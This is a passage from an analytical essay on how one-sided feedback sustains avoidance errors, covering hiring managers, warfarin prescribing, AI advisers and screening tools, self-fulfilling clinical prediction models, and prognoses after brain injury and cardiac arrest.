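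Benson and Lepage estimate that first experiences reduced later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the firm. That total is uncertain, since up to a tenth of their resampled estimates showed no reduction. Experiences later in a manager's career had shorter-lived effects. A bad experience with Black workers lowered the Black share of hires by 3.5 percentage points in the next round and a good one raised it by 2 points, but both effects had mostly faded after three rounds. Most managers kept hiring from both groups, which gave them some chance to correct themselves, but they did not appear to respond to the experiences of other managers in the same store.

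The decline after a bad first experience fits the model in Lepage (2024), *Experience-Based Discrimination*, in which bad experiences with a group can lead employers to discriminate against it persistently. Results from Lepage's experimental labour market supported the model's main predictions.

Senior executives who have had bad experiences also tend to be more cautious. In *Looking in the Rearview Mirror*, Dittmar and Duchin (2016) tracked the careers of more than 9,000 managers. They found that firms run by chief executives who had been through financial distress had less debt, held more cash and invested less than other firms. More recent experiences had a stronger influence. This is weaker evidence for the hot stove effect than the hiring study, because the executives may have learned something true about the dangers of debt. To show that they wrongly avoided debt, we would also need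 to know how their firms would have done with more borrowing.

### Doctors after a bleed

Warfarin is a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause severe bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used health records from Ontario to study how physicians react when one of their patients bleeds. They identified 530 physicians who had a patient bleed and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in both the 90 days before and the 90 days after. For each physician, they compared the last of these other patients before the bleed with the first one after it.

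The share of patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5% before the bleed to 41.9% afterwards. Adjusted for the patients' risks, the odds of a prescription fell by 21% (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The interval just reaches 1, which would mean no change, but the drop was clearer later. The odds were 40% lower for patients treated three to six months after the bleed, and still 28% lower at nine to twelve months. Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, another type of heart drug, did not change significantly, so the physicians had not simply become more reluctant to prescribe. About 92% of the patients were at high risk of stroke by the guidelines of the time, so many of the missing prescriptions were probably avoidance errors.

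Choudhry and colleagues then looked at 704 physicians whose patient with atrial fibrillation had a stroke while *not* taking warfarin. These physicians did not prescribe significantly more warfarin afterwards (odds ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.75 to 1.19). The study had a good chance of detecting a 30% increase in the odds, but could have missed a smaller one.

The hot stove effect predicts the long drop in prescribing after a bleed, because a doctor who prescribes warfarin less often sees fewer patients do well on it. The weak response to strokes is harder to explain this way, because the doctor could learn of a stroke without having prescribed warfarin, and the stroke was a reason to prescribe it more. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors regret harm from something they did more than harm from something they didn't do, and that dramatic bleeds are easy to recall. Blame could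 also discourage prescribing, because a bleed is easily linked to the prescription, while a stroke can look like the natural course of the disease.

Even a doctor who felt no regret would get lopsided feedback from warfarin. She can see when a treated patient bleeds, but not when the drug prevents a stroke. Prescribing it more would therefore correct a low opinion of the drug less reliably than returning to a good restaurant corrects a low opinion of its food. She would need to compare stroke rates in many treated and untreated patients. If doctors who had seen a bleed prescribed warfarin as often as before once they saw such figures, missing information would be a better explanation for their avoidance than regret or blame, whereas continued avoidance would point to regret or blame.

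### Losses that have not happened yet

Experience can also make an option look better than it is. In *Recommender Systems and Learning Traps* (2014), Ido Erev describes experiments in which 128 people chose 100 times between a sure payoff of zero and a gamble that nobody had described to them. After each choice they saw what both options paid. They behaved as if the rare outcome hardly counted. One gamble gained 1 shekel nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1, yet people chose it 58% of the time. Another lost 1 shekel nine times in ten and gained 10 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1, but people chose it only 27% of the time.

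Small samples make this worse, because a rare loss is often missing from them. A loss that occurs one time in ten is absent from 59% of samples of five and 35% of samples of ten. But Erev's participants had full feedback over 100 rounds, so most must have seen the rare outcome several times, and they still gave it too little weight.

Erev notes that the hot stove effect works against this when people see only the results of their own choices, because it makes them less willing to take the risky option. Suppose a gamble gains 1 point 95% of the time and loses 10 points otherwise. Its average gain is 0.45 points, so it is worth taking. A learner who judges it by her average result so far will value it at 1 point, more than twice its true value, until her first loss. If that loss comes within her first ten tries, as it does for 40% of learners, her average falls below zero and she gives up a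 good gamble permanently. The other 60% still overrate the gamble after ten tries.

When an option offers a rare large gain, both tendencies lead people to avoid it. Nine in ten people who try the second of Erev's gambles lose a shekel the first time. If they stop there, they miss the gain that makes the gamble worthwhile, and those who continue may still give that gain too little weight. Erev suggests that this is why people give up too early on activities that seldom succeed at first, such as exploring better ways to use software.

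### Staying too long after early success

People can also be slow to leave an option that has stopped working. Zhang and He (2026), in *Confidence Freeze*, had 99 people choose between two options, one of which won 70% of the time and the other 30%. The options swapped places four times without warning. In ten practice rounds beforehand, one group won 90% of the time and the other 60%. After the first swap, people from the luckier group sat through an average of 3.2 losses in a row before switching, compared with 1.8 in the other group. (The paper's abstract instead gives 6.2 losses for the luckier group, and some of its statistics are blank, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

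Some of this persistence could come from ordinary averaging. It takes nine straight losses to bring a person's average below one half after nine wins in ten, but only three after six wins in ten. But people in the luckier group also sometimes kept choosing the failing option after their stated confidence in it had dropped, which suggests that habit played a part too. In further experiments, prompting people to stop and reflect on their strategy, or showing them their recent results, shortened the delay by about one round.

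Early failure can make a person avoid a good option permanently, but early success with a bad option tends only to delay leaving it, because the person keeps seeing losses while they stay.

### Which error to expect

These mechanisms imply different errors in different circumstances. The next table assumes that people see only the results of their own choices and that the option is good unless stated otherwise.

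| Circumstances | Likely error | Correction if the person carries on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Results vary a lot and the first ones are bad | avoiding the option | unlikely |
| Small losses are common and large gains are rare | avoiding the option | unlikely |
| The option is bad, but its large losses are rare and none has occurred yet | taking the option | when a large loss comes, perhaps at great cost |
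| The option used to be good but has become bad | staying with the option | after a delay |

If people also see the outcomes of options they did not choose, the hot stove effect should disappear, but they may still neglect rare events. The effect should be strongest when there is an easy alternative, as there was for managers who could fill their vacancies from the larger group. It should be weaker when the person has a long record with the option, because one bad result then changes little. It should also be weaker when exploring risks little and there are clearly many rounds to come, as in many laboratory games. If such an experiment finds no hot stove effect, that is therefore only limited evidence about a doctor or manager who makes a few consequential choices a year.

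## How AI advice decides which options are tried

An AI system's low score can stop people from trying an option only after somebody decides how to use the score. That decision also affects who could later discover that the score was wrong.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to score 200 applicants for ten jobs. One applicant would do the work well but gets a low score, perhaps because the system's data contain few people with her background. The company could use the score in four ways.

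| What the company does with a low score | What the hiring manager sees | Who could notice the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| shows a warning beside the name | the application and the warning | the manager, if she hires the applicant anyway |
| ranks applicants by score | the application, if she reads that far down | the manager, if the applicants above turn the job down |
| leaves low scorers off a shortlist | only the other applicants | someone who checks the full list |
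| rejects low scorers automatically | only the other applicants | the applicant, who has no results to show, or a later employer |

The manager can disagree with the AI's warning about an option, but if the AI leaves the option out without her knowing, she has no chance to object. A rejected applicant can at least ask the company why. Wrongly avoiding a drug or a recipe leaves no rejected person to ask, so the error may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

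When people choose options from a ranking, a tiny difference in scores can determine whether they get any evidence about an option. If the manager interviews only the top forty applicants, she learns a good deal about the fortieth and nothing about the forty-first, even if their scores are almost identical.

Warnings and low rankings don't always stop people from trying an option, but in Denrell's model, trying an option less often is enough to preserve some of the bias. Denrell also applies the hot stove effect to online reviews. Shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, so those products get few new reviews that could correct the first ones.

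### What warnings and silence do to a decision

Leaving an option unmentioned may seem milder than warning against it, since people can still think of it themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether silence is neutral. In the study, 259 US clinicians decided whether patients with severe breathing problems needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. An AI system gave a separate prediction for each condition. For about half of the clinicians, it withheld the predictions most likely to be wrong and told them it deferred to their judgement.

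Before they began, these clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the disease. Even so, when the system withheld a prediction, they failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, while clinicians working without AI missed 31% in comparable cases. Unnecessary treatments hardly changed (41% against 40%), so withholding a prediction worked rather like advice not to treat. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions the system mentioned came to mind more easily. Users of an ordinary shortlist aren't told what it omits, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

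Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared advice to avoid options with advice to take them. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. In the experiment, 228 US critical care physicians made these decisions for written cases based on real patients. Each of the six complex cases had 14 to 16 possible treatment plans, and five sepsis experts had rated every plan in advance. Each physician handled four to six cases, one of them without advice. For the others, the physician saw one recommended plan, two or three plans to consider, or one to three plans to avoid.

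The AI system based its advice on 100 similar past patients. For each plan, it calculated the in-hospital death rate among the patients who had received it. It recommended the plan with the lowest rate and advised against those with the highest. This method can make a rarely used plan look dangerous by chance. Suppose a plan's true death rate is 20% and only five of the similar patients received it. There is a 26% chance that at least two of them died, which would give the plan an apparent death rate of 40% or more. With fifty patients, the chance of a rate that high would be below 0.1%.

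In three of the six cases, the system wrongly advised physicians to avoid a good plan. Unaided physicians chose the plans it advised against 15.5% of the time, but physicians who saw the advice chose them only 4.1% of the time. In the other three cases, the advice was sound and made almost no difference (5.2% versus 5.0%), because few physicians wanted those plans anyway. Expert users may often respond this way, since a warning can change their choice only when they were inclined to ignore the danger or when the warning is wrong.

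The drop from 15.5% to 4.1% calls for some caution because Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, and unaided physicians had chosen the listed plans with any frequency in only one of the six cases. The drop was also not significantly larger for bad advice than for good. Across all six cases, the share choosing a listed plan fell from 10.2% to 4.6%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.073).

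Advice to avoid an option had little effect on the overall quality of decisions. Physicians who received it chose an optimal plan 42.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. This difference was not statistically significant, but moderate harm is still possible because the confidence interval runs from a drop of nearly half in the odds of an optimal choice to a rise of about a fifth.

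Physicians compensated better for a bad recommendation than for a bad warning. Those who saw a single recommended plan chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, many of them picked a similar plan instead, which was often better. Physicians who saw plans to avoid chose optimally 42.9% of the time, about the same as if they had always followed the warnings (43.2%). They had learned which plans to drop but not which to consider instead, and 23 of them commented that they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

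The experiment measured single decisions, and it shows that a warning can steer experts away from a good option. It doesn't show how long they would stay away, because the physicians never found out how a patient fared and so couldn't learn from the outcomes over time.

A person who tries an option despite a warning may also judge it less favourably. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people rated songs after a music recommender predicted whether they would like them. When it predicted dislike, they rated the same songs slightly lower if the recommender was right 80% of the time than if it was right 20% of the time. Predictions that they would like a song made no significant difference. People might therefore keep believing a trusted adviser's warning even after a few tries that should have disproved it.

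### The record that users can see

People who use an adviser for long enough can judge it by its results, but they usually see results only for the options it recommended. Suppose two advisers each assess the same 1,000 options, half of them good and half bad. Adviser A recommends 400 of the good options and 100 of the bad ones. Adviser B is more cautious and recommends 250 good options and 20 bad ones. Users try everything their adviser recommends and nothing it rejects.

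| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Good options recommended | 400 | 250 |
| Bad options recommended (approach errors) | 100 | 20 |
| Good options rejected (avoidance errors) | 100 | 250 |
| Bad options rejected | 400 | 480 |
| Success rate that users see | 80% | 92.6% |
| Total errors | 200 | 270 |
| Share of all 1,000 options judged correctly | 80% | 73% |

B looks better to its users but makes more errors. An even more cautious adviser could recommend only the ten options it was surest of. If all ten were good, its users would see a perfect record, even though it had rejected 490 good options.

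B's caution can make it the better adviser. Compared with B, A gives its users 150 more good options and 80 more bad ones, so users are better off with B if a bad option loses more than 1.875 times what a good one gains. B's policy is clearly right for an adviser on wild mushrooms, but probably not for an adviser on novels. Users can't tell from the success rates alone which adviser suits them, because they also need to know how many good options each one rejected.

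If users trust an adviser more when its recommendations succeed more often, they will also see less reason to question its rejections. If A's users are disappointed often enough to try 10% of the options it rejects, they will find about 10 of the 100 good ones. If B's more satisfied users try only 2%, they will find about 5 of the 250 good ones. Yet checking B's rejections would be more worthwhile, since 34% of them are good, compared with 20% of A's.

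Complaints give developers the same distorted picture. If one user in ten complains after a bad recommendation, A's developers receive ten complaints and B's receive two. Copying B's stricter standard would cut A's complaints by 80%. It would prevent 80 approach errors but cause 150 new avoidance errors, which nobody would complain about. If A's developers took the drop in complaints as proof of improvement, they might tighten the standard again.

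Complaints don't always push in this direction, because the affected person can sometimes see a harsh decision and has a reason to contest it. In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, students who thought the AI system had marked them unfairly could ask for a human to regrade their answers, and none asked because they had received too many points. A developer relying on these requests would learn only about marks that students thought were too low, and might make the system too generous.

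A company can decide in advance how much each kind of error matters. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a firm whose algorithm can recommend hiring an applicant, advise against it or make no recommendation. They give separate weights to hiring a bad worker and failing to hire a good one, then choose the recommendations that minimise the total weighted error in the manager's final decisions. In an online hiring task, the best version was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice mainly when they were unsure. People using it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone.

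A penalty for avoidance errors stops a developer from ignoring them on purpose, but she still has to estimate how often they happen without seeing them.

### Advice that excludes and flags that trigger inspection

A low score can lead people to collect more evidence rather than less. A bank that suspects fraud may block a customer's payment, or it may phone her to ask about it. Blocking excludes the payment, but phoning is a form of inspection, and the customer can correct a false alarm when she answers. A fraudulent payment that gets a good score prompts no call, so that mistake can persist.

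The asymmetry therefore reverses, as it did for the factory inspector who ran more tests on batches that looked bad. Whether a system excludes options or triggers inspections depends on how people use its scores. An employer could reject every applicant with a low score or give low scorers a second interview to check the score.

| | Low scores exclude | Low scores trigger inspection |
|---|---|---|
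| Evidence after a low score | less | more |
| Error that people soon discover | recommending a bad option | flagging a case that is fine |
| Error that tends to last | rejecting a good option | passing a case that is not fine |
| Likely effect of tuning on complaints | more rejections | fewer flags |

In both columns, tuning on complaints reduces visible errors but increases hidden ones. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 brain scans, 50 of which show bleeding. An AI tool flags 45 of these, along with 95 scans that show no bleeding. Radiologists who open the 140 flagged scans find that about two thirds are false alarms, so they may ask for fewer flags. If the developers raise the threshold, the tool will probably miss more than the five bleeds it already misses. Radiologists can catch those misses if they also read every unflagged scan with the same care, but they will catch fewer if they read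 them later or more quickly.

In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, many respondents saw the rate of such false alarms from a tool that flags bleeding in the brain as a major practical barrier.

False alarms can be easier to accept when checking them is simple and humane. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* reports interviews with patients about software that would warn their care team of a possible relapse. Most thought an alert should lead a clinician to contact them, and those who expected this tended not to worry much about false alarms, because they could explain that they were well. The patients did not want the software to make decisions by itself. If a clinician changed a patient's treatment without talking to her first, a false alert might go unnoticed.

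When a system raises no alert, people may take that as a sign that all is well. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this "AI omission trust". They argue that it grows as clinicians come to trust a system, because when a reliable detector raises no alert, there seems to be nothing to find. If a radiologist then overlooks a tumour that the system also missed, the incident report may record her mistake but not the AI's. Karraz and Shahin have not yet tested this hypothesis. The clinicians who undertreated patients when the AI withheld a prediction may have made a similar inference, despite the system's instruction not to.

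An inspection corrects a false alarm only if the inspector is willing to overrule the system. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The mark should have been 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had.

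When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they believed it came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they believed it came from AI. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 22% larger for the AI group. When the mark was too generous, teachers left a larger gap, about 1.9 points, but the source made no significant difference. The AI label thus made teachers correct unfairly low marks in particular less, even though they had everything they needed to correct them.

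In two of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI system that made either systematic false positives or systematic false negatives. The type of error had no significant effect on how often people followed bad advice. A general warning that AI can be wrong led people to copy fewer of its errors and to carry less of its bias into later samples that they classified alone. This carryover suggests that people could keep repeating an adviser's mistaken rejections after they stop using it. In both this study and the marking experiment, people could check the advice against evidence on the screen, which a manager can't do for an applicant she never meets.

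### Whether people learn which advice to trust

People learn to rely less on a bad adviser when feedback is prompt and complete. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In one experiment with 420 students, some of whom received only a brief hint instead of a conversation, the AI was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about, the AI always argued for a wrong answer.

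Some students conversed with the chatbot and learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, 67% of them gave in if the chatbot had been right before, but only 21% did if it had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% gave in to the previously accurate chatbot and 48% to the inaccurate one, a difference that could be due to chance. In two similar experiments, Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and fell when students learned of errors, but showed no consistent change without feedback.

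If people trust an adviser until they see it fail, an adviser whose failures they rarely see will keep most of their trust. This would favour the cautious adviser B, but the chatbot experiments don't test that, because students got feedback either on every question they discussed or on none. Each question also had only two possible answers, so learning the result of one answer revealed the result of the other, which one-sided feedback doesn't do.

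*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* summarises earlier research as showing that false alarms usually reduce trust less than misses do, which has encouraged designers to build systems that flag too much. But a miss can reduce users' trust only if they find out about it. If people check a case only when the system flags it, users may learn of every false alarm but hardly any misses.

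In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge whether faces in photographs belonged to someone over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Over 160 rounds each, people moved their estimates towards the recommendation by an average of 7 percentage points, and by more when it contradicted a strong opinion. They did not learn the true ages during the experiment, so the results show how advice changes beliefs but not how feedback changes trust in the advice.

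The simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes selective feedback. Its simulated users can solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or check it, and they get accurate feedback about the AI only when they check. Users who accept answers unchecked get a noisier signal that makes the AI look better than it is. This could explain how people come to trust an AI system too much, but the difference in feedback is an assumption of the simulation, not evidence that real users behave this way.

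None of these experiments settles how trust in AI develops when people see results only for the options they take. The bean game with false notes comes closest to the right design, but its players believed the notes came from other people. A direct test would give players an AI adviser that recommends some bad options and rejects an equal number of good ones. Half of the players would see only the results of their own choices, and the other half would also see the results of the options they passed up. If the first group trusted a cautious adviser more than the second group did, and kept avoiding the good options it had rejected, one-sided feedback would be the likely cause.

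## Predictions that come true because treatment was withheld

Unlike the diner who avoids a restaurant, a doctor who withholds a treatment still gets some evidence, because she sees what happens to the patient. If he dies, his death seems to confirm that treatment would have been pointless, even if it would have saved him.

The hospital's records still lack the forgone outcome, how he would have done with treatment, but they look complete because they list a patient with a poor prognosis who died. The hospital has real deaths on file, unlike an employer who only assumes that everyone she rejected would have failed. If hospital staff use those deaths to check or retrain a prediction model, the original prediction will look right. A self-fulfilling prediction is one that stays accurate, or becomes more so, because people act on it.

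### A harmful model that looks more accurate

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show how a prediction model can harm patients while appearing to perform as well as before. In their main example, a medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients whose predicted survival is above a threshold. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they fall below the threshold. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

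Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if a group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the centre starts using it.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can be far too pessimistic about everyone and still have a high AUC.

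Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40% survive with it and 20% without. The model learned from treated patients, so it predicts 60% and 40%, and the centre sets the threshold at 50%.

| | Old policy: treat everyone | New policy: treat only slow-growing tumours |
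|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All survivors | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours | 60% | 75% |
| Share of deaths that were from the fast-growing group | 60% | 66.7% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the two shares above it. It rises because survival in the two groups now differs by 40 percentage points instead of 20. Twenty more patients die within six months, and anyone who monitors only the AUC will think the model has improved.

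### When a fall in accuracy is good news

The proof covers a deliberately simple case with two groups of patients in fixed proportions, where some patients in each group survive and some don't. The old policy treated everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only one group. If the treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, then reserving it for patients with the better prognosis cannot lower the AUC. This holds however accurate the model was on the old data, so a good validation result doesn't protect against it.

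Whether such a policy does harm depends on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone, the policy takes an effective treatment away from the patients with the worse prognosis, and more of them die. If it used to treat no one, the policy gives the treatment to the patients with the better prognosis, and more of them survive. Both changes widen the gap in survival between the groups and raise the AUC.

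Because treatment changes for only one group, anyone who knows the old policy can tell from the change in AUC whether that group is now better or worse off.

| New policy | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat patients likely to do well | treat everyone | harm | benefit |
| treat patients likely to do well | treat no one | benefit | harm |
| treat patients at high risk | treat everyone | benefit | harm |
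| treat patients at high risk | treat no one | harm | benefit |

The bottom row includes the common use of prediction models to find people who need preventive treatment. Suppose 40% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group would have a heart attack, and a hospital starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. For every 200 patients, the drug prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups have become more alike. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success. If the hospital dropped the model for its poor accuracy, the heart attacks would return.

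Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. But their table applies only under the conditions of the proof, which most hospitals don't meet because doctors already treat some patients and not others, and models use many features. The researchers recommend using the table only to check afterwards whether a model that a hospital adopted without proper evaluation may have done harm.

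### Why calibration doesn't settle it

Calibration is another common measure of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy case, a calibration check would show a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. Survival is lower because the centre stopped treating these patients, but the obvious conclusion from the check is that the model was too optimistic.

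Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital's decisions have not changed anyone's chances. The model makes the same predictions before and after, so if they match the results both times, each group of patients must have had the same results both times. Either no group's treatment changed, or it changed only for groups where the treatment made no difference.

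They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That is too strong when a treatment has side effects. Suppose the centre had instead stopped irradiating the slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided a treatment that did nothing for them. The theorem shows only that the model didn't change the outcome it predicts. (It also relies on there being just two groups. If many kinds of patient share one prediction, a new policy could help some and harm others while their average stays the same.)

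### What happens when the model is retrained

Suppose the centre retrains its model on patients from the new policy. The model now correctly predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. It is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.71, so it passes both checks. But 20% is the survival rate without radiotherapy. If the centre later lowers its threshold to 30%, these patients would qualify for radiotherapy again under the original model, which predicts 40%, but not under the retrained one.

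More retraining would leave the prediction at 20%, since the centre already withholds radiotherapy from these patients. Predictions can keep falling if each one leads doctors to withhold more care, or if other conditions get worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that selects patients for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure, so he doesn't get ECMO, and he dies. After retraining on several years of such cases, the model predicts 0% for patients like him. If ECMO had improved enough by then to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them receive it.

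Retraining can also undo a success. If the hospital with the heart drug retrained its model, the predicted risk for the high-risk group would fall from 40% to 20%. If the hospital treated only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it would then stop giving this group the drug, and their risk would go back up to 40%.

One remedy is to treat some patients without the model's influence and retrain it on their outcomes. If the cancer centre kept treating some of its patients under the old policy, it would see that 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, notes that such hold-out groups are hard to set up for models that predict death.

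### What a randomised trial would show

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns doctors or teams to work with or without the model. In the radiotherapy case, 50% of patients would survive with the teams that treat everyone and 40% with the teams that use the model, although the model's AUC would be higher with the teams that use it. If each patient were randomised separately, about 390 patients per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in survival. Randomising whole teams requires more patients, because patients of the same team tend to have similar results.

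Comparing survival before and after the centre adopted the model might also expose the harm, but a new drug or a change in referrals could hide it or create a false alarm. Comparing patients who got good and bad prognoses would be even less reliable, since sicker patients get worse prognoses. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose in *Actions Have Consequences* to assign predictions at random to find out whether they affect outcomes. By their formula, detecting a drop in survival from 40% to 20% takes at least 40 patients per prediction, and a drop from 40% to 38% takes about 4,600. These are minimums, and a study would need about twice as many patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. They acknowledge that such tests can be unethical, and giving random prognoses to dying patients clearly would be.

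Trials of access to a model are easier to justify, but Balcarcel and colleagues point out that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients or the model may have changed. A successful trial of one version also doesn't show that the next will work. *Just Trial Once* (2025) warns that an update can worsen outcomes if it is less accurate for an important group of patients, even when it is more accurate on average.

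A better kind of model would predict each patient's survival both with and without the treatment. For the cancer centre, it would predict 60% survival either way for slow-growing tumours, but 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing ones, so the centre would know whom to treat. But a centre that has always treated everyone has no untreated patients to learn from. Records from hospitals that treated only some patients can help only if researchers can account for why those patients got the treatment. Otherwise, they need a trial of the treatment itself.

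### Evidence from life support

So far, proofs, simulations and hypothetical cases show that a model could cause this kind of harm, but they don't show that one has. The closest evidence from real care concerns doctors' own prognoses and simple bedside point scores. Doctors might respond to an AI prognosis in the same way, since wrong AI warnings seem able to steer experts away from good treatments.

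Decisions about life support are the clearest case because the patient usually dies soon after doctors withdraw it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to let him die. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. Such decisions are common. *Burying our mistakes* reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

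In *Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictive models after intracerebral hemorrhage*, Zahuranec, Morgenstern and colleagues (2010) studied 487 patients with bleeding in the brain. The ICH Score, a widely used point score, predicted that 39.9% would die within 30 days, and 42.7% did. This close match hid large errors in opposite directions. Among the 35% of patients with an early do-not-resuscitate order, the score predicted that 64.8% would die, and 83.5% did. Among the rest, it predicted that 26.6% would die, and 20.8% did. Zahuranec and colleagues warn that ignoring these orders can make a model seem more accurate than it is. Some of the gap could come from differences in health that the score missed, since doctors probably wrote more orders for patients who looked worse.

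A do-not-resuscitate order should only stop doctors from trying to restart the heart. In practice, patients who have one often receive less care in general, as *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* found for brain haemorrhage. After the hospital in that study introduced a package of more active care, the share of patients with early orders fell from 27.5% to 16.1%, with no sign that this led to harmful resuscitation attempts.

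*Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed 109 patients with severe brain haemorrhages at five US hospitals. Their doctors planned to give full support for at least the first five days. The ICH Score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but only 20.2% did. After 90 days, 27.1% had died, 21.5% were bedridden and needed constant care, and 29.9% could at least walk without help.

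Early pessimism may not have caused the whole 30-point gap. The score was more than ten years old, and care had improved since. The study also left out 148 patients who received early do-not-resuscitate orders, and they were older and more deeply unconscious than those who took part. Morgenstern and colleagues compared patients with others who had the same score, which removes only some of this bias. The study makes it likely that the score was too pessimistic for patients who get full support, but it can't show how many patients elsewhere died because doctors gave up early.

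The evidence is more mixed for cardiac arrest. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,431 patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. For each patient, a few experts from a panel of 38 estimated the chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. All of them put it below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in 16%, and they disagreed in the other 48%. They agreed on a chance of at least 5% in only 70 cases. These are opinions about patients the experts knew had died, so they show how uncertain many of the prognoses were, but not how many patients would have recovered.

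*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. Their doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks, so recovery could be observed directly. A year later, a third of the patients had a good outcome. A single bad sign in the first week could be misleading. Of the patients who later did well and had the relevant test, 17% lacked normal pupil and corneal reflexes that week, and 11% had a brain-wave pattern that doctors regard as highly malignant.

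By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two bad signs, and none had a good outcome. With so few patients, the true recovery rate could be as high as about 20%, but Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy in which, again, no patient with two bad signs had a good outcome. They also checked 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. On average, these patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued care. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* likewise reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients whose doctors continued life support despite poor findings.

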